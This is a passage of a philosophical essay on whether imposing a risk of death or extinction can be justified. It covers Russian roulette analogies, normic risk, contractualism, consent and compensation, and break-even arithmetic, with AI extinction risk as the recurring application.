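"Normal" here does not mean common or customary. Nozick had suggested that roulette differs from driving because it has no value for society and is not a normal part of people's lives. Smith replies that making toast would be no worse if few people owned toasters, and that a long tradition of low-risk roulette would hardly make it acceptable. He allows that the lower probability of harm may make firing one of 100,000 revolvers less bad than firing the only one, but denies that doing so could ever be as innocent as making toast.

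It is less clear why people should have a right against normic risk in particular. Smith tentatively appeals to responsibility. The man is fully responsible if the revolver goes off, but if the toast leads to a fatal fire, the death is partly due to faulty wiring or a gas leak that he neither knew about nor controlled.

The account works well for car crashes, since a crash usually needs an explanation such as failed brakes or a driver who lost consciousness, but less well for exhaust fumes. In one version of the river case, Smith supposes that the amount of the chemical each person receives varies within a range and that only the highest amounts do harm. An injury would then need no special explanation, so he compares dumping the chemical to low-risk roulette. Exhaust fumes seem similar, because some people breathe in more than others and some of them become ill. On this reading, a driver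 may infringe nobody's rights by risking a crash but infringe many people's rights by running the engine, so the account would still not justify ordinary driving.

### A one-in-a-million chance of extinction

Smith doesn't discuss extinction, but his account implies that imposing a one-in-a-million chance of it could be a grave wrong or could infringe no one's rights, depending on how the risk arises. Suppose a machine draws one ticket from a million and releases a lethal virus if the ticket is marked. The marked ticket could come up as easily as any other, so whoever starts the machine infringes the rights of everyone alive. If the same virus were kept in a laboratory, and could escape only if several reliable barriers failed on the same day, an escape would need a special explanation. The researchers might therefore infringe no one's rights, even if the probability were the same.

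His closest example, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, is about rational choice. A stranger demands a man's wallet and threatens to start a nuclear war that would kill billions of people. Even if the threat has only a one in a billion chance of being real, the expected number of deaths is several, which seems a good reason to hand over the wallet. Smith thinks the man may keep it, however terrible the war would be, because it would be highly abnormal for the stranger to be telling the truth. He leaves open whether it would also be reasonable to take the threat into account.

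Smith raises a problem for his own theory that is more serious for catastrophic risk. In his example, 20 supports hold up the roof of a building damaged by an earthquake, and the roof will fall if any of them fails. Engineers have tested each support, so a failure would be abnormal. Under the rule for combining ranks, the roof collapsing is no more normal than the least secure support failing. But if each support had an independent 1% chance of failing, the roof would have about an 18% chance of falling, which is slightly worse than the odds of Russian roulette, and it would be strange to move in and ignore that risk.

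A nuclear arsenal may resemble the roof, since a war could start through any of many faults and misunderstandings, each of which would need a special explanation. Smith leaves the roof problem open in that paper. In a later paper, *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk* (2026), he answers Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson, who criticise his theory partly on the ground that risks add up. He argues that reinterpreting the idea of maximal risk avoids their criticisms to an extent.

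Smith mentions that the two measures could be combined by accepting one right against high normic risk and another against high probability. This seems the most defensible version of his view. It again raises the question of where the probability threshold lies, but the exact answer doesn't matter for large risks, because any plausible threshold is far below one in six. A project with a one-in-six chance of killing everyone would infringe people's rights even if the disaster would be abnormal. Whether a one-in-a-million risk infringes them would still depend on how the disaster might come about.

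With a new technology, people may also disagree about whether a disaster would be a malfunction or the ordinary course of events. Hunt and Yampolskiy think that a machine nobody can control would probably destroy humanity in the ordinary course of events, while its developers may regard such a disaster as a malfunction. They can't use Smith's test to settle this until they agree on how the machine works.

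### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson grants everyone a right not to be put at risk, then asks what could override it. Risk analysts usually answer that the total benefits must outweigh the total risks. He tests this with a gas leak in a chemical factory. If the manager sends in the only competent repairman, he has a 90% chance of dying. If the manager lets the gas out instead, each of 10,000 people nearby has a one-in-1,000 chance of dying, so about ten deaths can be expected. Comparing totals favours sending in the repairman, but Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse because it would be unfair to the repairman.

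Hansson allows people to exchange risks. Everyone may drive and expose others to danger, as long as each person gains more from the arrangement than she loses. A stricter rule, under which each risk must benefit the person exposed to it, would prohibit ordinary driving, because Hansson gains nothing when strangers drive around Stockholm and they gain nothing when he does. The risks exchanged need not be of the same kind. For example, a woman and a man may live near different factories and each use only the products of the factory near the other, so that each bears a small risk for the other's benefit.

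An exchange can be unfair even to people who benefit from it. Hansson imagines a society in which one class lives in safety and the other does all the dangerous work, with the workers only slightly better off than they would be outside society. To rule this out, he requires that a person's exposure to a risk be part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

This condition distinguishes the toaster from the 100,000 revolvers without a probability threshold. The neighbour also cooks, so she is better off if people may use kitchen appliances, but she gains nothing from letting people fire revolvers at others, however rarely it kills anyone.

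Deciding what counts as one system is harder. Suppose a country has excellent hospitals and schools and one reckless laboratory. A citizen may be much better off there than living alone, even with the danger from the laboratory. If the whole country is the system, its benefits could excuse almost any project. The condition is more useful if it compares the country with and without the laboratory. Hansson calls his proposal preliminary and says that it needs further specification, and what counts as a system is one of the things left to specify.

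### What people could reasonably reject

*Contractualism*, a theory developed by the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, also requires that an act be justifiable to each person separately. An act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that would allow it. People may object only on their own behalf, and many small complaints cannot combine to outweigh one large one. For example, it would be wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort, because none of them has a complaint as strong as his.

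Contractualists disagree about how to compare complaints when nobody yet knows who will suffer. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Over a lifetime, each has a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury from a part that falls off an aeroplane. *Ex ante* contractualists judge a person's complaint by her prospects before the planes take off. On their view, flying is permissible because a one-in-a-million risk gives her only a weak complaint, while passengers would lose a great deal without air travel.

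According to *ex post* contractualists, the relevant complaint belongs to whoever ends up injured. Nobody knows who that will be, but with ten million people at risk, somebody will almost certainly be injured. That person's complaint is stronger than any passenger's, so on this view flying is wrong. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford objects that this reasoning would make ordinary life extremely burdensome.

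Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with an example, described in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018), in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save all the children but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Suppose that for one child, Ann, full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. The risky vaccine is then worth 9.99 to her, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose it. The same is true of every other child. But about a thousand children will probably die with the risky vaccine, so ex post contractualists have to choose the other one.

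Rüger finds this argument seductive but thinks it proves too much. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate boxes. The villain will either shoot the one person whose box cannot stop a bullet, or fire at the other 25, who will survive with permanent disfigurement that reduces the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists would save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's prospects are slightly better if the villain shoots the person in the weak box (about 9.62, compared with 9.52), so Frick's view seems to require letting that person die. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should make such a difference.

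Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes discounting complaints for objective risk but not for mere ignorance. This might help Zeta, because someone is already in the weak box and only the observers are uncertain who it is. But it creates a difficulty for Russian roulette, because the bullet's position is just as settled once the cylinder has stopped. The proposal would therefore have to judge the spin and the shot together.

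Barbara Fried, a legal scholar, challenged the assumption that risk is a special case. Rüger quotes her remark that "no conduct, judged ex ante, is certain to harm others". For example, a man who points a gun at someone's head and pulls the trigger may have forgotten to load it. If she is right, contractualists can't begin with a rule for certain harms and add another for risks, because every real act is a risk. Ex ante contractualists then have to distinguish murder from making toast mainly by the size of the risk and the benefit. Ex post contractualists, who give the eventual victim's complaint its full weight, may have to forbid making toast as well, because even at odds of one in billions, somebody will probably die once people have made enough of it.

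In Endörfer's version, the ex post view also counts more strongly against aviation than against a one-in-six chance of extinction, which is hard to accept. It gives a harm its full weight only if at least one person is almost certain to suffer it. Falling aeroplane parts are almost certain to harm someone, but a project that has a one-in-six chance of killing everyone, and will otherwise kill no one, will probably harm nobody. Endörfer allows that ex post contractualists might discount complaints in such cases, and notes that they disagree about how.

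Endörfer thinks compensation makes the ex post view less restrictive. He describes an Amish farmer called Jeb, who never flies and loses an arm to falling debris. The philosopher Rahul Kumar would allow aviation if airlines took due care and anyone they injured had a right to compensation. Endörfer argues that the ex ante view doesn't support this right, because it would compensate Jeb only for the tiny risk he bore. If losing an arm called for a million dollars, a one-in-a-million risk of losing it would call for one dollar. The ex post view can explain why Jeb should receive the full amount. But compensation could never make a gamble with extinction acceptable, since nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

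### The road and the revolver

The World Health Organization estimated that about 1.19 million people died on the world's roads in 2021, or 15 in every 100,000. The average person's risk for the year was about one in 6,700. At that rate, one pull of the trigger carries as much risk as about 1,200 years on the road. The 25% chance of extinction from AI that Stuart Russell attributed to Dario Amodei would equal about 1,900 years. That 25% is one person's judgement, while the road figure is based on records of deaths.

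These figures overstate the risk that any one driver imposes on other people, because they combine the risks from all traffic and include drivers who crashed without involving anyone else. Any one motorist adds very little to a particular pedestrian's risk.

A catastrophic risk can give each person no greater chance of death than an ordinary one. A technology with a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone would expose each person to about as much risk as seven years of traffic. A one-in-a-million chance would equal about two and a half days of traffic. Someone who objects to risks of that size would have to appeal to the number of people who would die together, or to how the risk and its benefits are divided, and not only to each person's chance of death.

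Most people benefit from traffic, even if they never drive, because ambulances and food deliveries use the roads, whereas the sleeping woman gets nothing from the shot. A new technology might benefit everyone too, but often only if it works, while the benefits of roads already exist.

Drivers also accept roughly as much danger from others as they impose, though this exchange is worse for a child who walks to school than for an adult with a car. The developers of a dangerous technology might die along with everyone else, but this doesn't make the arrangement reciprocal in Hansson's sense, because the danger to the developers doesn't give other people a comparable benefit.

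People can stay away from busy roads, though they can't avoid traffic entirely, and a town can lower its speed limit after a bad year. Hansson gives an example in which making seat belts compulsory would cut a region's road deaths from 400 a year to 300. With so many accidents, chance largely evens out, so officials can be fairly confident that the rule would save about 100 lives a year. He points out that this isn't true of nuclear war and other extreme disasters. Nobody could change the rules after an extinction, and there is nowhere to go to avoid one.

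People accept driving only under certain conditions. They require drivers to pass a test, carry insurance and stay sober, and they punish those who race through a school zone even if no child is hurt. So the objection from ordinary life defeats a blanket ban on imposing risk without consent, but not the narrower claim that someone who imposes a large, one-sided and avoidable risk owes a justification to the people exposed to it.

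Hansson argues that a person exposed to a risk is entitled to a reason why *she* should be exposed to it, so showing that the risk is worth taking overall isn't enough. A developer doesn't give her that reason by pointing out that she also drives a car. He might still have one, for instance if the project would protect her from a worse danger or if she had agreed to take the risk.

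## Can consent make the gamble permissible when everyone is at risk?

A surgeon who cuts open a patient does nothing wrong if the patient has agreed to the operation, but doing the same to an unwilling stranger would be a serious assault. Consent makes this difference because the patient has a right not to be cut, which she can waive. According to the Risk Thesis, people also have a right that others not put them at risk. If so, they can presumably waive that right too.

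Consent covers only what a person has agreed to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to what someone else does to her "under a certain description". A patient who agrees to an examination for cancer has not agreed to take part in the doctor's research. To consent, she must also understand the risk, agree freely, and be capable of making the decision.

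People can also take risks that need nobody else's consent. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, describes an old hermit with no family or friends who swims for pleasure even though he might drown.

When another person pulls the trigger, the effect of consent depends on why the shot would be wrong without it. If it would be wrong because the shooter dominates the woman he fires at, she is no longer dominated when she can tell him to stop at any moment. If it would be wrong because of his attitude, her consent may change less, because a man who would fire at a willing friend for amusement still cares too little whether she lives.

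### Commonwealth v. Atencio

*Commonwealth v. Atencio*, decided by the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts in 1963, concerned a game of Russian roulette in which each player pointed the gun at himself. In October 1961, Stewart Britch, James Atencio and James Marshall spent a day drinking wine in Britch's room in Boston, and the conversation turned to Russian roulette. Marshall saw that the revolver held one cartridge, spun it, put it to his head and pulled the trigger. It didn't fire. Atencio did the same, also without firing a shot, and passed the gun to Britch, who spun it, pulled the trigger and was killed. The evidence didn't settle who owned the gun or who had suggested the game. If the revolver had six chambers, there was about a 42% chance that at least one of the three men would die.

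A jury convicted both survivors, Atencio and Marshall, of manslaughter, and the court upheld the convictions. They argued that the men had played three separate games of solitaire, in which each endangered only himself. The court replied that the jury could find "a mutual encouragement in a joint enterprise". Even if Atencio and Marshall had no duty to stop Britch from playing, they had a duty not to join him.

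The court also considered two decisions from other states in which appeal courts had cleared drag racers of manslaughter after a competitor died in his own car. It said those cases were different because a racer's fate depends largely on his skill, whereas a roulette player's depends on the chance position of the bullet.

The court assumed that Britch's estate could not have won damages from the survivors, because he had played voluntarily. But it held that the state had its own interest in his not being killed by reckless conduct, whether his own or other people's, and his consent did not remove that interest.

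Someone who thinks that adults may risk their lives as they please can reject this as paternalism. It is also doubtful how well Britch could consent after a day of drinking, although the court did not rely on that. Like *Malone*, the case leaves open whether the game would have been wrong if nobody had died, but it does show that people can consent to something that still isn't permitted. If everyone on earth agreed to a gamble with extinction, nobody alive could complain of being put at risk, but someone who takes the impersonal view could still object to the loss of all the lives that would have followed. The people who agreed could not waive that objection, because it isn't a complaint on their own behalf.

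### Eight billion vetoes

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines riding in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge begins to lift. The driver asks, "Shall we try and jump it?" Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver did at least ask for their consent. Häggström complains that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

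It is hard to say what asking everyone at risk for consent would involve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in medicine, a single patient with no expertise can overrule any number of doctors. Häggström argues that if everyone affected by a large engineering project had the same power, such projects would in effect be forbidden, and the technological progress that has created so much wealth would stop. But if people don't have that power, some will bear the effects without having consented. Häggström quotes Hansson's view that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

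Unanimous consent from eight billion people is very unlikely, even if each person is almost certain to agree. If each person independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, we would expect eight refusals, and the chance of getting none would be about one in 3,000.

A narrower veto would block fewer projects. People could have one only over projects with a serious chance of killing everyone, which would exclude railways, vaccines and most factories. The veto would need a minimum probability, since Häggström notes that even crossing a street could conceivably start a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe. With that minimum, it would have stopped very little of the progress he has in mind. But one person could still block a project that everyone else wanted, even one that protected them all from something worse.

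Local vetoes can work better. Swedish law, for example, lets a municipality veto a repository for spent nuclear fuel on its territory. A municipality is a small body that can reach a decision, and if it refuses, the developer can look for another site. A gamble that puts everyone's life at risk can't be moved elsewhere.

Hansson also objects that engineers often can't identify precisely whose consent they need. Extinction removes this difficulty, because the answer is everyone.

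### Consent to changing the climate

Philosophers have examined this problem most closely for geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming. The sunlight-blocking particles that Baum discusses would affect everyone on earth, and nobody could opt out. Under the Oxford Principles, a leading set of proposed rules for the field, researchers should, wherever possible, "notify, consult, and ideally obtain the prior informed consent" of the people their research affects.

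In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong gives two reasons why consent might matter here. It could make the decision legitimate by giving institutions the justification they need to offer the people under their authority. It could also justify putting particular people in danger. Wong concentrates on legitimacy and asks whether explicit, implied or hypothetical consent could provide it.

Explicit consent, in which people say yes, would be practically impossible to collect from everyone. If the effects last for generations, it would also require agreement from people who don't exist yet. Wong adds that people may not be able to give valid consent when scientists don't understand the risks, or when refusing wouldn't change what happens to them.

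Ignorance of the odds may be less of an obstacle to consent than Wong suggests. Patients can validly consent to experimental drugs whose dangers nobody knows, if the doctors admit how little they know. A person could accept a gamble with unknown odds in the same way, as long as its promoters did not pretend to know them. The lack of any way to refuse is a harder problem. A woman may sincerely welcome a project, but her approval does not authorise it if it would go ahead whatever she said.

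### Agreement inferred from behaviour

Under the implied consent argument, people who already accept a technology with a similar level of risk can be taken to accept this one without being asked. For example, a developer might claim that anyone who has accepted the risk of seven years of traffic has implicitly accepted a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction, since both pose about the same risk to that person's own life.

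Wong thinks such inferences rest on doubtful assumptions. They require an objective scale for comparing the risks of different technologies, although the probabilities for a new technology may be unknown. They also assume that people's values stay the same over time and across different parts of life, so that what someone accepts as a consumer shows what she would accept as a citizen. Wong warns that even if these assumptions were true, the experts who knew the scale could decide for everyone else without consulting them. The comparison with traffic is also flawed because a person may accept a risk to her own life without accepting the same risk to everyone she loves at once.

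Another version infers agreement from the use of the technology. Many people use AI products willingly, and a company might say that they have accepted the risks of developing more powerful ones. But someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has agreed to use a product whose description did not include a chance of human extinction. She also can't escape the danger by closing her account. David Hume made a similar objection in 1748 to the theory that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared such people to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

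This argument applies at most to people who use the technology. People who refuse to use it have given no sign of agreement, yet they run the same risk. A five-year-old who plays with her mother's phone has not agreed to the risk either, and people not yet born have had no chance to use the technology.

### What people would agree to

*Hypothetical consent* is the agreement people would give under stated conditions. The conditions may be ideal, with fully rational people choosing under fair rules, or they may include the scarcity and unequal power of the real world. Since nobody has to be asked, this kind of consent can in principle cover everyone, including infants, and it is also the easiest kind to claim.

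Wong reports the well-known objection that hypothetical agreement is not actual agreement, so it is unclear why it should bind anyone. A defender can reply that the conditions capture certain values, such as fairness. But then those values seem to provide the whole justification, and the defender could appeal to them without mentioning consent. Wong also doubts that everyone could accept one set of conditions. A project that reshapes the planet raises questions about what makes a good life and a good society, and reasonable people disagree about the answers.

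Medicine suggests a limit on hypothetical consent. A doctor may operate on a man left unconscious by a car crash because he would presumably agree if he could speak. But if he is awake and refuses, she may not operate on the ground that a more rational man would have agreed. Hypothetical consent can replace actual consent only when the person can't answer, so it doesn't bind the dissenters, who have refused the gamble.

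Consent on someone else's behalf works better for young children, whose parents routinely accept risks for them, such as the side effects of a vaccine. Parents are supposed to use this authority for the child's own good. A parent who let someone play Russian roulette on their child for a large sum would abuse that authority, even if the money paid for the child's education.

Consent may not make sense for people not yet born. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) considers whether the consent of future generations could justify changing the genes they will inherit. He finds the debate confused and concludes that the principle of informed consent gives no reason to restrict the practice. Extinction makes the difficulty worse, because if the gamble fails, the future people whose consent was in question will never exist. On a person-affecting view, none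 of them will have been wronged, while on the impersonal view, the loss of their lives would be very bad whether or not anyone could have consented for them.

### Putting it to a vote

Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent doesn't suit projects on this scale, but he doesn't think the companies may therefore go ahead without asking. He wants "democratically legitimate collective consent", given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In 2025, he thought neither condition was met. He would want such elections even if there were no danger of extinction, because he expects a successful project to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society.

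Democracies routinely bind dissenters to majority decisions. A citizen who voted against a tax still has to pay it, partly because she had a vote and partly because she can campaign to repeal it. The second reason does not apply to extinction, since there would be no later election. A vote to start a dangerous project could be reversed for a while, if the project moved slowly and the government kept the power to stop it, but the decision that exposed everyone to the danger could not be.

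There are also things that no majority may do. If nine people on an island voted to play Russian roulette on the tenth, the vote would not make it permissible. By contrast, in a gamble with everyone's life, the majority faces the danger too, so it isn't simply exploiting the minority. But if nine out of ten friends voted to play and then forced the tenth to take his turn, he would still have a serious complaint, even though they all ran the same risk.

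Wong describes a proposal by David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer that might answer this complaint. In 2009, they wanted informed consent to be one of the norms for geoengineering research. By 2013, they had replaced it with political legitimacy, and held that a decision is legitimate if it comes from legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. This avoids the veto, but the requirement to respect moral rights raises the original question again. If people have a right not to face a one-in-six chance of death for the sake of someone else's project, an institution that approved the project would violate that right.

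The requirement to represent everyone affected is also hard to meet. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would leave out about 96% of the people at risk. Nuclear-armed states have the same problem, because their voters cannot consent for the citizens of neutral countries. Roughly a quarter of people are under fifteen and can't vote anywhere. Governments and parents make decisions for children, but a child may have more years to lose than the adults who vote.

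Wong thinks people's views about consent follow from their views about politics. Those who believe that everyone affected should take part in decisions will want explicit consent, while those content to elect representatives may settle for less. He doesn't say which side is right. One approach he suggests is to argue for a theory of democracy and derive the kind of consent from it. Another is to fit the kind of consent to the technology and to the beliefs of the people concerned, so that an indigenous community, for example, could give or refuse its agreement through its own customary laws. The second approach suits a project in one region, but a gamble with everyone's life affects communities with every kind of political belief, and they can't each decide separately whether to take it.

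### Paying people instead of asking them

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asked why people who are willing to compensate someone should need her consent before infringing her rights. On his account, a payment compensates her if it leaves her no worse off than she would have been without the act. For example, a driver who knocks down a fence can compensate the owner by paying for a new one.

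Nozick gave several reasons for sometimes forbidding an act even if the person who does it would compensate the victim. One is that people would still live in fear if they knew that anyone was allowed to break their arms as long as he paid them afterwards. Another is that compensation only restores the victim to where she was, whereas if the other person had needed her consent, she could have bargained for a share of his gain.

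Compensation for a risk of extinction would have to be paid in advance, because nobody would be left to receive it afterward. The developers of a dangerous technology could, for example, give everyone alive a sum of money before turning it on. If people may not refuse, this is a forced sale at a price set by the buyer. Someone who returned the money would still be in danger. For a large risk, there may also be no adequate price, since the dead can't spend money and their families would be dead too. A fund for children would pay out only if the gamble succeeded, and people not yet born could receive nothing until the danger had passed.

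The compensation might be in kind, such as a promise of better medicine for everyone. Such a benefit of the project may help to justify the risk, but offering it to people is not the same as getting their permission.

### Majorities and polls

In practice, people who demand consent ask for less than a veto for everyone but more than a promise of benefits. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström grants that requiring everyone's consent would effectively ban building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He asks instead for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population". If that meant 60%, more than three billion people might still not have agreed. Majority consent is a weaker requirement than the taxi driver's standard, under which any passenger could refuse, but it is far more than any company or government has obtained for such a project.

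The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter of October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public buy-in. "Buy-in" is vaguer than a majority of the world, and could mean anything from a referendum result to favourable public opinion. But the letter does not treat public support as a substitute for safety, which fits the lesson of *Atencio* that a game may be wrong to play even when every player consents.

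Opinion polls are the nearest thing to a count of the public's views. Häggström wrote in 2025 that polls suggest a silent majority in favour of slowing the race towards superintelligence, at least in the West, citing press reports on surveys in the United States and Britain. But even a good poll isn't consent, because people outside the sample haven't authorised the respondents to accept a risk of death for them. Respondents also answer in a few seconds, often without having thought about the subject, and nothing happens if they change their minds. A different question might have produced a different result.

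Polls can still be evidence against a claim of consent. If a developer says the public supports his project and a careful survey finds that most people oppose it, his claim is false. But a survey that found most people in favour would not give him permission, because the respondents only reported an opinion. So the polls Häggström cites would be useful evidence that the companies lack a mandate in those countries, but they would not show what could provide one.

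### Who decides which risks are acceptable?

A vote would also depend on what voters thought the danger was. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that a narrow group of researchers has defined existential risk in terms of its own values. They call the group's outlook the techno-utopian approach and trace it to Bostrom's early papers. It combines the hope that technology will transform human beings, the view that the best future has the most total well-being, and the view that the very long term matters above all else.

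Under Bostrom's definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it permanently fails to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would therefore count as a catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone. A voter who consented to a dangerous technology in order to lower "existential risk" might think she was only protecting her grandchildren's lives, when she was also preventing a quiet future she would have liked.

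Cremer and Kemp also complain that the media have reported Ord's one-in-six figure as the chance of extinction, although it also includes other permanent losses. Anyone who consented based on those reports would not be well informed.

Cremer and Kemp think it very dangerous to give a "tiny minority" special power over humanity's future. Most researchers who study existential risk work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their money comes from very rich donors. Cremer and Kemp give an example of how values can shape advice. Ord regarded AI as the largest contributor to existential risk this century, but by their account his book *The Precipice* recommended research on making advanced AI safe, rather than delaying it, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. Other people, given the same estimate, might have decided not to build it.

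Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, and that nearly everyone would agree that human extinction should be avoided, whatever their other values. Their criticism is therefore weaker against the claim that a one-in-six chance of killing everyone is a terrible risk than against claims about what would make such a risk worth taking. Someone who longs to live a thousand years and someone content with eighty may agree about how bad extinction would be but disagree about how much risk of it to accept.

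They want a wider range of people to take part in these judgements, through surveys and organised deliberation. Hansson similarly objects that informed consent lets people only accept or reject a ready-made proposal, when they could have helped design the alternatives. A citizen offered only a dangerous technology or none at all might have preferred a slower project or a less powerful machine. Deliberation could bring out such options and leave fewer people objecting to the final choice. Anyone who still objected would have been heard, but would not have agreed to the risk.

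## How large a benefit would justify a one-in-six chance of death?

The housemate who fires at the sleeping woman offers her nothing in return. But suppose she would gain something if she survived, such as extra years of life. Her death would be just as bad, yet the gamble as a whole might be good for her.

Whether a benefit justifies the risk depends partly on who receives it. If someone pays a man a million dollars to fire the revolver at his housemate, she bears the risk and gets nothing. The total benefit might seem to outweigh the risk, but only because it includes his profit from endangering her. A company that builds a dangerous technology may hope to enrich its shareholders and cure diseases, but only the cures would give everyone else something in return for the risk.

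Rewarding the woman wouldn't replace her consent, but anyone who wants to justify the gamble by its benefits has to say how large those benefits must be.

### The break-even point

Let B be the value of the woman's life without the gamble and G its value if she takes the gamble and survives. Death counts as zero, and *p* is the probability that she dies. The gamble has an expected value of (1 − *p*)G, which is greater than B when

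*p* < 1 − B/G

The simplest way to use the formula is to count every year of life equally. If the woman has 40 years left, a one-in-six gamble breaks even when surviving it gives her 48 years, because five sixths of 48 is 40. With two bullets in the gun she would need 60 years, with three 80, and with five 240. A 1% risk breaks even with only about five extra months, and a one-in-a-million risk with about 21 extra minutes.

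In ordinary Russian roulette, G equals B, so the formula allows no risk. The taxi driver in Häggström's example wants to jump the opening bridge to save his passengers five minutes. For someone with 40 years left, five extra minutes would justify a risk of about one in four million, and the driver's 1% risk is roughly 42,000 times as high. By contrast, a sick man with one year to live could accept a 95% risk of death for a cure that would give him twenty years. Bostrom uses the same arithmetic when he compares advanced AI to surgery.

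The same benefit can justify the risk for some people and not others. Suppose a technology would add ten years to everyone's life. A man with ten years left would double his remaining time, so he should accept any risk below 50%. A child with 80 years left should accept no more than 11%. A one-in-six gamble would be good for the man and bad for the child, but they can't choose separately if the technology endangers everyone.

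Counting death as zero also assumes that the woman's only loss is the years she would have lived. If her death does further harm D, such as causing her children grief, the condition becomes *p* < (G − B)/(G + D). If she considers that harm as bad as losing 12 years, 48 years would justify a risk of only about 13%, and she would need more than 50 years to accept a one-in-six risk.

### Why most people would refuse 48 years

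Few healthy people with 40 years left would probably play Russian roulette to gain another eight. One explanation is that the extra years come last, when a person is likely to be frail and many of her friends will have died. If each year is worth 2% less to her than the one before, she needs about 54 years in total, or 14 extra, to break even. If each is worth 5% less, no number of extra years is enough, because even living forever would justify a risk of only about 13%.

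She might also refuse because she is averse to risk. She could value distant years as much as near ones and still care more about avoiding the worst outcome than about getting a good average. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of rational choice allows for this. Expected value multiplies what the woman gets if she survives by the probability of surviving, which is five sixths. In Buchak's theory, a cautious person may multiply by a smaller number instead. If she uses the square of five sixths, or about 0.69, she needs 58 years.

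Expected value may also be the wrong rule for this kind of choice. Consider a gamble with a 99% chance of immediate death and a 1% chance of 4,001 more years. Its expected value is just over 40 years, so someone with 40 years left who follows the rule would take it. A defender of the rule can reply that 4,000 years are not worth a hundred times as much as 40. That may be true, but nobody has lived that long, so the decision would depend on a guess about what such a life would be worth.

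Averages are a good guide when gains and losses even out over many similar cases, as in Hansson's seat-belt example, but a person who dies has no later gains to offset the loss.

### The price of a bullet

The economist Richard Zeckhauser imagined a captor who forces a woman to play but first lets her pay to have one bullet removed. He asked whether she would pay as much to go from four bullets to three as from one to none. Most people feel they would pay much more to remove the only bullet. Either purchase lowers the chance of death by one in six, but removing the only bullet makes her completely safe.

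Standard economic theory gives the opposite answer, assuming that money is useless to her once she is dead. With one bullet in the gun, she has a five-in-six chance of living, so she should be willing to buy safety at any price that leaves her life worth at least five sixths of what it is worth now. With four bullets, removing one raises her chance of living from two in six to three in six. She should then accept a life worth only two thirds as much as her current one, because a three-in-six chance of that life is worth the same as a two-in-six chance of her current one. So she should pay more when there are four bullets, since she will probably not live to spend what she keeps.

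By the same reasoning, she should pay as much to remove one bullet from a gun loaded with four as to remove both bullets from a gun loaded with two. Most people find this absurd, including some who accept the theory. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought the ordinary answer showed a loss of nerve. But the woman may value complete safety for its own sake, or she may care about her heirs. If she valued money equally whether she lived or died, she would pay the same to remove one bullet from either gun.

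The puzzle matters for public policy because governments often ask what people would pay to be safer. A government that followed their answers might spend heavily to eliminate a small danger while neglecting a large one that it could only reduce, even if reducing the large one would save as many lives.

Economists face a related problem because they often value a loss by the smallest sum that would fully compensate the person who suffers it. Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, pointed out that by this test, leaving bequests aside, killing someone immediately has an infinite cost, because money is no use to her when she is dead. But people accept finite sums for small risks of death, so researchers following the economist E. J. Mishan had priced the risk that a project imposed on each person rather than the deaths it would cause.

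Broome argued that this takes unfair advantage of people's ignorance. He imagined a project that is certain to kill several people, whose names a computer has placed in a sealed box. Everyone will accept a modest payment for the risk while the box stays shut, so the project passes the test, but it would fail if someone opened the box, because the people named would refuse any sum. The method would also favour a project that kills a thousand unknown people over one that kills a single known person.

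He thought that if no amount of money could compensate a person for death, this would only show that money is a poor measure of death's harm, just as roses would be a poor measure of a serious loss if no number of them could make up for it. He did not conclude that life is infinitely valuable, or that every project that causes a death is wrong.

The argument is weaker against a gamble that may kill nobody, because the list in the sealed box might be empty. But the example still counts against developers who could learn more about the danger but would rather get people's agreement first.

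Broome (2022) argues in *How to value a person's life* that the badness of a risk is proportional to its probability, but that the payment a person requires to accept it rises faster, because money is worth less to someone who may not live to spend it. The break-even formula has the same pattern. To accept a risk *p*, the woman needs a gain of at least *p*/(1 − *p*) times what she already has. This is 20% for a one-in-six risk and 500% for a five-in-six risk, so a risk five times as high requires a reward 25 times as large. No reward is large enough for certain death, even though the life she would lose is worth only 40 years.

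Broome makes an exception for fairness. Like Hansson in the repairman case, he thinks it can be unfair to concentrate a danger on one person. A gamble with everyone's life looks fair by this standard because everyone faces the same danger, but it could still fail Hansson's own test if a few people received most of the benefits.

### Growth and the risk of extinction

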